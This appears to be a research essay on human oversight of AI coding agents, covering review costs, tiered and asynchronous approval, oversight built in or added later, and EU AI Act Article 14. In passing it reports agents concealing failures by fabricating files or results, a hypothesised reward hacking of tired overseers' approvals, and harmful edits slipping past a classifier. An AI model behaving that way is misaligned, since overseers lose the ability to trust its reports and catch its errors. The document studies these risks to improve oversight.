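In *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This figure covers all Claude Code use. It is plausible, since removing most prompts lengthens the gaps between them, but it doesn't mean that agents do nine times as much work.

The gain depends on how long each interruption lasts. Suppose an agent used to wait 15 seconds for approval after every minute of work, and now works for nine minutes between waits. The share of time it spends working rises from 80% to 97%, so it gets through about 22% more. If the user is often away and each wait lasts five minutes, the agent gets through almost four times as much. Fewer interruptions therefore help most when people leave agents running alone. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company,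 told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning. Under the old default, the agent might have stopped at its first approval request and waited all night.

### What happens when reviewers can't keep up

The company that He and colleagues studied set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled.

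| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing than before, but the total number of pull requests had tripled, so the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment. Pull requests labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than similar ones by the same author.

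The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise when the company cut back on human review. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the missing reviews were worthless. He and colleagues warn that reverts are a coarse measure that misses outages, hard-to-maintain code, and defects nobody has found yet. The results also come from a single company with no limit on its spending on AI tools.

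This company was able to double its output because it cut back on human oversight when the two conflicted. Anthropic has faced the same pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint there. Employees now spend more of their effort managing agents, such as by monitoring them or building tools that show what the agents are doing. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the share of interactive Claude sessions devoted to this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein gives a figure of 29% for the infrastructure group.

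That is a considerable burden, but it has to be weighed against what the agents produce. Anthropic's engineers made five times as many code commits (saved sets of changes) as six months earlier. Commits are a poor measure of value, and meta-work includes jobs other than oversight. Even so, oversight seems to take up only part of the gain from agents.

### Ways to make review cheaper

The most promising way to reduce the cost of oversight is tiered review, in which a person looks only at the riskiest actions. At the invented costs used above, reviewing all of an agent's 1,000 actions would cost $500 and prevent $680 of expected loss. If software could pick out 50 actions that carried 80% of the risk, reviewing only those would cost $25 and prevent $544.

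Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a prototype along these lines. Vorwerck says a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Users of auto mode also add their own tiers. One engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, requires approval before his agent messages people. Their habits fit the break-even rule, although Anthropic chose which customers to feature.

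Tiered review only works if the software sorts actions correctly. In the tests of auto mode on vague requests, many of the harmful changes skipped the check because they were edits to project files. Sorting also affects how much people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

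Sending fewer actions to a person might also improve the person's decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired, and finds that a guard that escalates more actions can let more harm through. That result comes from a model rather than an experiment with people. When Yan tested people, those who received fewer prompts because they had set rules in advance blocked fewer of the unwanted actions. They also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes they had spent on the rules. But the test covered only 18 actions, and someone who used the same rules for months would spread those minutes over thousands of actions.

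Batch review lets reviewers switch attention less often, though they still have to read nearly as much. It works poorly when each action depends on the one before, because a mistake in the first can make the rest of the batch wrong.

With asynchronous approval, the agent saves its state, sends its question and does other work until the answer arrives. This cuts idle time, but the person then has to remember what the task was about. Eight of the 12 participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted to leave the agent running and review its work later. Another participant said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back."

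Several agents can also compete for the same person's attention. One engineer at Anthropic compared them to children, who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. An approval queue should therefore show what each request is holding up and what could go wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load and tracking how long requests wait. If the queue grows too long, the company can pause low-priority agents or add reviewers, which is safer than letting reviewers approve requests faster.

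Running automated checks in parallel with the agent's work can remove some of the delay they add. The check in *SAFETY SENTRY* takes 1.57 seconds and the agent takes 3.75 seconds per step, so a check that ran alongside the next step would add almost no time. But the next step usually depends on the result of the action being checked, so the software would have to run that action provisionally and undo it if it failed the check, as Caper does. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment, would still have to wait for the check to finish.

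### The cost of finding a mistake late

Skipping a review saves time now but may lose more later. *Counting the Bandages* calculates this tradeoff from an experiment in which consultants did a task designed to be too hard for GPT-4. Those without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those who had GPT-4 and some advice on using it were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. They saved 11.5 minutes but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often, so they saved about 47 minutes for each extra wrong answer (11.5 ÷ 0.245). Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if finding and fixing a wrong answer later took less than 47 minutes of a consultant's time.

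GPT-4 is long out of date, but the method still works. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the 20-second approval has a 13.6% chance of catching it, the approval saves time on average only if the mistake would take more than about 41 hours to fix.

Mistakes also get more expensive when later work builds on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a model of how much autonomy an agent should have. Its expected cost per action can be written as:

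T(a) = (1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa)

The variable a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. When h is smaller than c, cost is lowest at a = (c − h) ÷ (2βh). If that value is more than 1, cost is lowest at full autonomy (a = 1).

Suppose a review costs $0.50 and the expected harm is $0.15. If errors don't spread (β = 0), reviewing nothing is cheapest. If β is 1.5, reviewing about 22% of actions is cheapest, but it saves only a cent per action compared with no review. If β is 5, reviewing about 77% is cheapest and costs roughly half as much as no review. These values of β are only illustrations, and the model overstates the value of human review because it assumes that reviewers catch everything. But it shows why a review that looks too expensive for a single action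 can save money over a long run of connected actions.

Early review can save more time than it takes. If an agent misreads a request at 10 p.m. and works until 5 a.m., a two-minute look at its plan could prevent a night of wasted work. The overnight agents at Nuro have some protection against this because their tasks come with a score that shows whether each change has helped. When a task has no such score, a person needs to check the agent's approach before the agent builds much on it.

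## Can oversight be added to an agent system after it is built?

The oversight someone can add to an agent after it is built depends on whether they built the agent or bought it. A builder can change the harness long after release, while a customer can usually change only the settings and the systems around the agent. For example, a company that buys a coding agent can protect its important branches on the server the same day, but it can't make the agent list its assumptions before deleting anything, because only the builder can change that part of the software.

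### The case for core design

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the needs of overseers as being as important as the agent's capability. They say developers now measure success mostly by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as separate from the quality of the system. An agent that finishes 5% more tasks is an improvement by those measures, even if its users catch half as many of its mistakes.

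An agent system's design largely determines how hard it is to oversee. The builder decides how long the agent works between reports, how much text it produces and what it records. A screen added later can only show what the system recorded. Passi and Singh point out that the records are scattered across plans, tool calls, memory and context, so users often can't find out why an agent changed strategy partway through a task, even when the software has logged everything. Builders also tend to start from what is easy to display, such as a scrolling log of tool calls, when they should start from what a user needs to notice.

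Commercial incentives also make oversight harder to add late. Companies sell agents on how little they interrupt people, but oversight needs points where someone can inspect or stop the work. A builder who adds those points at the end has to slow down a product that customers already like. This helps explain why late additions are often minimal, but it doesn't show that they can't work.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight should not be a "governance add-on", but many of their remedies require no change to the agent. An organisation can schedule breaks for overseers, rotate them, audit past decisions, and make sure that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it. Their position makes most sense as a claim that oversight should influence design decisions from the start, even though some of the measures will sit outside the software. Theirs is a position paper and includes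 no experiment comparing early and late design.

### How careless approvals could train an agent

One argument for making oversight part of the core design is that customers have no access to the model's training. Developers often improve a model using signals such as users' approvals, complaints and whether a task was completed. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which tired users approve plans that are easy to skim, and training then leads the model to produce more such plans.

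Suppose an agent writes 200 equally flawed plans, 100 detailed and 100 short and confident. An alert overseer approves 20 of each kind, while a tired one approves 50 of the detailed plans and 80 of the confident ones. Training on the alert overseer's approvals favours neither style, but training on the tired overseer's favours confidence. These numbers are invented, but they show that the loop can occur even if nobody wants a persuasive agent. It requires only that approval stops being a good measure of whether someone checked the plan and found it correct.

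Mitchell and colleagues call this reward hacking of human oversight. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to capture, and here the measure is weak because it relies on a tired person. They also raise the worse possibility that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could choose plans or explanations that hide a problem. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, substituting sources or fabricating files. That research shows that agents can hide failures, but it doesn't show that they learned to do so from tired people's approvals.

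The full loop remains a hypothesis. There is some evidence that tired users check less carefully, since Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions. Mitchell and colleagues also cite findings that people prefer and trust models that agree with them. There is no evidence yet that developers train on careless approvals without filtering them, or that this changes how agents write their plans. A developer could test for such a change by training one copy of a model on approvals from the start of long sessions and another on approvals from the end, then counting how many flawed plans each copy gets past fresh reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a simpler warning sign, an agent whose style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

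If the loop exists, a customer can't fix it with a better approval gate, because the developer does the training. The developer wouldn't have to redesign the agent to fix it. Mitchell and colleagues say approvals should count in training only if someone audits them against an independent measure of oversight quality. For example, a developer could plant known errors in some sessions and discard the approvals of users who missed them.

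### What builders and deployers owe the user

Passi and Singh object to making the user solely responsible for a system that nobody designed for oversight. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure that others helped cause. A programmer who answers 200 approval prompts a day could easily become one. If an approved command destroys a customer's data, the log will show that the programmer approved it, but not that the prompt left out a crucial fact.

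They therefore divide the work. Builders should connect each part of the output to the steps that produced it, provide controls, and explain what those controls change. Deployers, the organisations that bring agents into a workplace, have to give overseers time, training and authority. Someone must have the authority to halt an agent, revoke its credentials or make it run a task again. Deployers should also decide in advance what counts as an incident, and include cases like the single-fly shortcut, where the result was acceptable but the method was not.

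Some of this is much easier to arrange before a purchase. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers adopt an agent only if they get access to incident logs and the right to an independent assessment. Without these terms, a company may discover after an accident that the vendor has the only useful record and no obligation to share it.

Baum and colleagues offer a way to decide who must answer for a failure. The person in charge must answer for it if she set poor limits or never inspected the results. The provider must answer for it if she set reasonable limits and the software failed to follow them. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm, because one party's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's.

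Baum and colleagues distinguish being answerable from being to blame. Someone who took every reasonable precaution, and so did nothing wrong, may still owe an explanation to a colleague whose confidential draft the agent sent to a stranger. This moral argument doesn't settle who should pay compensation. It does give organisations a practical reason to keep records of the agent's limits, actions and inspections together, since nobody can give a proper account without all of them.

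### Setting the limits before the agent starts

Baum and colleagues also want limits in place from the beginning, and they illustrate why with the agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a sensible reason, such as a full calendar or an unfamiliar sender. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week it mainly turns away students who need supervision. The head of the group would object to this pattern, even though she might have approved each refusal.

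Approving each action would therefore not have helped, and it would have taken away the benefit of having the agent. Looking at the totals afterwards could reveal the pattern, but only once students had missed their meetings. Baum and colleagues conclude that she has to state what matters before the agent acts. They want her to specify four things:

| What to specify | Possible entry for the correspondence agent |
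|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep Tuesday and Thursday mornings free for research |
| Boundaries | Never send an unpublished manuscript outside the group |
| Considerations to weigh | Supervising students matters more than press interviews |
| Conditions for asking a person | Ask before declining the same student twice |

She then inspects the results and revises the entries. The first version will be incomplete, because people often discover what they care about only when they see it go wrong.

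A customer could enforce some of these entries from outside the agent, for example with a mail server that holds attachments or a small program that counts how often the agent declines each student. But no outside layer can make the agent weigh a student's problem against a journalist's deadline. That depends on the model and on the harness giving it the relevant entries at the right moment. Baum and colleagues add that the software must be able to store reasons and exceptions as well as flat rules, keep records that a person can read across many actions, and apply revisions quickly, without retraining the model each time.

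They think current systems don't fully meet these demands, and that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until they do. They draw this strong conclusion from a philosophical argument, without testing whether people can write such limits well. Two experiments described earlier give mixed evidence. Yang and colleagues found that a sentence stating the limits greatly reduced mistakes by both agents and checks, but they took the sentence from the answer key. In Yan's study, people who had to write their own rules mostly chose to be asked later.

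A more detailed prompt isn't always better, either. Scientists in the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed debated how much of the scientific method to put in their prompts. A sparse prompt left the agent to guess, but a full one, with intermediate steps and helper functions, required the scientists to do much of the thinking themselves. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, while the full prompt cost more because it used more tokens.

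Baum and colleagues also concede that written limits and regular inspections can become "oversight theatre", in which the documents exist but don't influence what the agent does. This can happen even when developers start work on oversight early.

### The case for separate layers

The alternative is to leave the agent mostly alone and build oversight around it. One advantage is that the checks are more independent of the agent. Neither a server rule nor Anthropic's classifier for auto mode uses the agent's explanation of why an action is safe, so the explanation can't mislead them. However, a check that runs on a language model is only partly independent, because it can misread a vague request just as the agent did.

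A separate layer can also work with more than one model. A rule that protects the main branch applies to every agent that connects to the server, and still applies after the company switches vendors. Sun and colleagues used the same method of organising evidence with eight monitor models, without retraining any of them.

Separate oversight layers are also easier to improve. Anthropic could respond to Apollo Research's attacks by giving auto mode's classifier more facts, without waiting for a new agent. If oversight depended on habits a model learns in training, each correction could take much longer and might also change other behaviour.

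Auto mode is the best-known example of oversight added late. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026, when Claude Code already had users and approval prompts. Those prompts made the addition practical because the harness already had to stop before an action and wait for an answer, so Anthropic could let a classifier answer where a person used to. A builder whose harness ran every command immediately would have had to create that stopping point first. Auto mode therefore shows that a builder can add a check late to a harness that already pauses before actions, but not that a customer could add one to a closed product.

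Monitors that read finished records need no retraining, but they also depend on a detailed record, which many products don't give users. Separate oversight layers can also miss actions that don't pass through them, such as the harmful edits to project files that never went through auto mode's classifier.

### Which functions need the agent's cooperation?

"Oversight" covers several functions, and the answer depends on the function. The second column of the table below lists what a customer could wrap around a finished agent without the builder's help, and the third lists what the harness has to do. None of these changes requires retraining the model.

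| Function | Wrapped around the agent | Needs the harness to cooperate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Record commands, file changes and network connections | Link each action to the plan, the subagent and the request behind it | Engineering reasoning |
| Gating | Block actions at the server or network | Send every action to the check, wait for its answer and return the reason for a refusal | Experiments on checks inside a harness; engineering reasoning for outside blocks |
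| Sandboxing | Limit files, networks and accounts | Let the agent request more access | Small experiment on a built-in sandbox; engineering reasoning for adding one later |
| Resuming | Freeze the whole machine and restart it | Save the pending action and avoid repeating finished ones | Engineering reasoning |
| Rollback | Restore files or an entire sandbox from a copy | Return the agent's own history to the same point and keep a list of outside actions | Experiment for restoring a sandbox; engineering reasoning for the rest |
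| Recording reasons | Have a monitor infer decisions from the available record | Write down assumptions and rejected options when the agent makes the choice | Experiment for monitors; engineering reasoning for built-in notes |
| Carrying user intent between agents | Very little, unless the layer can see both the user's request and the delegated task | Attach the user's words to each delegated task and label who wrote what | Engineering reasoning, with indirect support from an experiment |

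An outside layer works best when it can judge or limit the effect of an action. It can detect that a file has disappeared or that a program is trying to reach a website. It has much more trouble determining what the agent was in the middle of doing, and why. After the branch deletion, a server log could show which account deleted which branches and when, but not that the agent had taken "old" to mean unchanged for six months.

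Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's gating check with their own, Caper, and reduced harmful outcomes, which is good evidence that the check can be a replaceable part. The file edits that escaped auto mode are equally good evidence that a check can't help with actions the harness never sends it.

The experiment with Magentic-UI tested sandboxing together with other built-in protections, using the team's own attacks, so the argument that a customer can add a sandbox later rests on how operating systems work. A container can cut off an agent's network access however the agent was built. The limit applies even if the agent can't recognise it, though the agent will work better if it can do so and ask for access.

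Freezing a whole machine is a crude way to pause an agent. The saved copy of the machine may preserve the program's memory, but a login can expire or a website may close the connection during the wait. If the machine stopped after sending a payment but before recording it, the agent may send the payment again when it restarts. A harness designed for pauses can stop the agent at a safer point, such as after it has recorded the payment.

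The same division applies to rollback. Caper restored a saved sandbox when its check refused a command, and needed no information about the tools' contents to do so. But if a customer restores yesterday's files while the agent keeps today's conversation, the agent may continue as if the changes it made today were still in place. Only the harness can reliably keep the files and the conversation consistent.

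None of these studies tested whether having an agent record its reasons as it works helps overseers more than a monitor does. Monitors often miss problems in code they have read, but the agent's notes also come from the model and can be incomplete or wrong. A note made before an action at least shows what the agent reported at the time, and software can compare it with what happened afterwards.

Carrying the user's intent is the hardest function to add from outside. A check around the second agent receives only the first agent's instruction. If the agents come from different companies, their builders have to agree on a format that carries the user's words along with the task. Yang and colleagues' results suggest this would be worth doing, but their study put the limits directly into the request and didn't test whether the limits survive being passed between agents.

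To test directly whether oversight can be added later, researchers would give two groups of overseers the same model and tasks. One group's harness would be built from the start to record assumptions, save its state and pass on the user's words. The other group would get an ordinary harness with a sandbox, an outside log and a monitor added afterwards. Researchers would plant the same mistakes in both and compare how many mistakes people caught, how long it took and what each version cost to build. The experiments on auto mode and Caper tested only whether particular checks work.

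Until someone runs that test, builders have an engineering reason to prepare early. They may not know which check they will want in two years, but they can route every action through one point in the harness, save the run's state and label the source of each instruction. If they wait, they may have to rewrite every tool that bypasses that point.

### Will people, tools or alignment make this unnecessary?

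Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to giving overseers' needs so much weight. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, so designing agents around today's lapses of attention might entrench a temporary problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents are harder to judge than search engines and change too quickly for people to adapt in the same way. They also cite research which found that training models to reason better made them more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool returned. If the errors change, habits that people learned from last year's agent may not help with this year's.

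Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* recognised more silent defects in the second round, which is some evidence that people adapt. If people's needs will change, as supporters of the objection argue, builders should prefer screens and checks they can replace over a single style of oversight fixed deep inside the agent.

Others argue that better tools and more transparency are enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since several of their own proposals are tools. But they caution that an explanation helps only someone who reads it critically, and that it can be wrong or make the agent's answer seem more convincing. The experiments support both sides. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the screen that explained combined effects helped people refuse harmful requests, but the Microsoft team's linked display didn't help people catch more wrong answers.

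Tools also can't fix the conditions under which people work. If a company pays developers more for approving more changes, they have a financial reason to ignore even a clearer warning. An overseer who doesn't understand databases won't become competent just because the software highlights the right line. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want employers to change targets, assign qualified people and limit long sessions, which a software vendor can't do for them.

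The most ambitious objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, will remove the need for oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, while organisations are already using agents. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, because users have different and sometimes conflicting needs. Training on people's preferences won't remove the need for oversight if those people prefer answers that make them less careful. Replacing human ratings with another model's weakens human correction further.

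Another possible reply is that the agent in the branch case lacked a fact about what the user meant, and better intentions wouldn't have supplied it. A well-aligned agent would probably ask more often, but somebody would still have to answer. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested kept to limits stated in the request. This is encouraging for alignment, but it also shows how much depends on a person stating those limits.

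The objection supports reducing oversight more than it supports removing it. If harmful actions become ten times rarer, each review prevents a tenth as much expected loss, and many routine reviews will no longer be worth doing. A highly reliable agent can also be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, Passi and Singh warn, because users grow complacent. As agents improve, it therefore makes more sense to rely on enforced limits and keep human review for a few serious decisions.

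### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, takes a position on part of this dispute. *Article 14* requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

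The oversight has to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both, but it has to identify them all before the system goes on the market or into service. The law therefore allows oversight to be a separate layer, but a provider can't sell a high-risk system and leave the customer to work out how to oversee it.

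The system must also come in a form that lets the overseer do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples in the table are for an agent that screens job applications.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Learn that it often misreads foreign qualifications, and notice a sudden rise in rejections |
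| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Review some applications before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Interpret the output correctly | See which requirement an applicant failed and the evidence for it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Return a rejected applicant to the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt it before it sends more rejections, with a list of those it has already sent |

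The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police, migration, border control and asylum work where this requirement would be disproportionate.

Baum and colleagues argue that limits written in advance can help satisfy Article 14, provided that people can inspect the results and still stop the agent. They also cite Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. The Act thus gives design duties to the builder and organisational duties to the deployer, much like the division Passi and Singh make.

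### Which agents does it cover, and from when?

Article 14 applies to an agent only if the agent is a high-risk system. High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and border control. The second is AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, including AI that serves as a safety component. An agent that tidies a software repository would normally fall into neither group, even though it can do a lot of damage there.

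In July 2026, the EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Under the regulation, the term should apply to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A system meant only for convenience, automation or better performance doesn't qualify merely because it is inside a regulated product.

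The same amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The institute maintains an online copy of the Act, and its *Article 14* gives the new dates for human oversight.

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
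| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the oversight duty doesn't yet apply to either group, although most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The law presumes that a system which follows these standards complies with the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

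### What counts as effective oversight?

Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no test for it. It doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch, how long they should have for each decision or how many approvals are too many. The text leaves it unclear whether a company has complied if it supplies a clear explanation and a working stop button, but its staff still approve most of the dangerous actions they review.

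In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar where experts in law, psychology and computer science discussed this gap. The legal group concluded that legal criteria alone can't determine how much oversight is sufficient, because someone has to judge how much risk is acceptable. Participants also raised unresolved questions about how the Act applies to highly autonomous agents, whether it permits them in high-risk settings at all, and how to interpret the exception for systems that perform only a "preparatory task". The Act places no duty of oversight on people who use AI privately, which exempts many individual users of agents.

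The stop requirement is also unclear for agents. A machine may be safe once it stops moving, but an agent that stops halfway through transferring records can leave two databases inconsistent. The seminar group on recruitment asked what a "safe state" means for a system that doesn't operate in real time. For an agent, it might mean finishing or reversing the current step before stopping, which requires the rollback and resume functions that are hardest for a customer to add.

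The Act also doesn't describe a suitable interface. Faas and colleagues asked people who had just checked an AI system's exam marking what they would need. The participants wanted to understand the system's abilities and decisions, which Article 14 also requires, but they also wanted a clear role, meaningful work and contact with other overseers. These last three may affect whether people stay attentive over months, though the workshops didn't test this.

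The seminar participants proposed measuring a system's performance with and without oversight, along with the overseer's workload and the time needed to resolve a problem. A provider could plant known errors in realistic tasks and report how many of those errors overseers caught using the interface it intends to sell. That would be much better evidence of effectiveness than a list of features, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require this test.

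Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on a provider's obligations. Baum and colleagues say it is unclear whether writing detailed limits for an agent could count as such a modification. If it did, a company that tried to improve oversight after buying an agent could become legally responsible for much more of the system.
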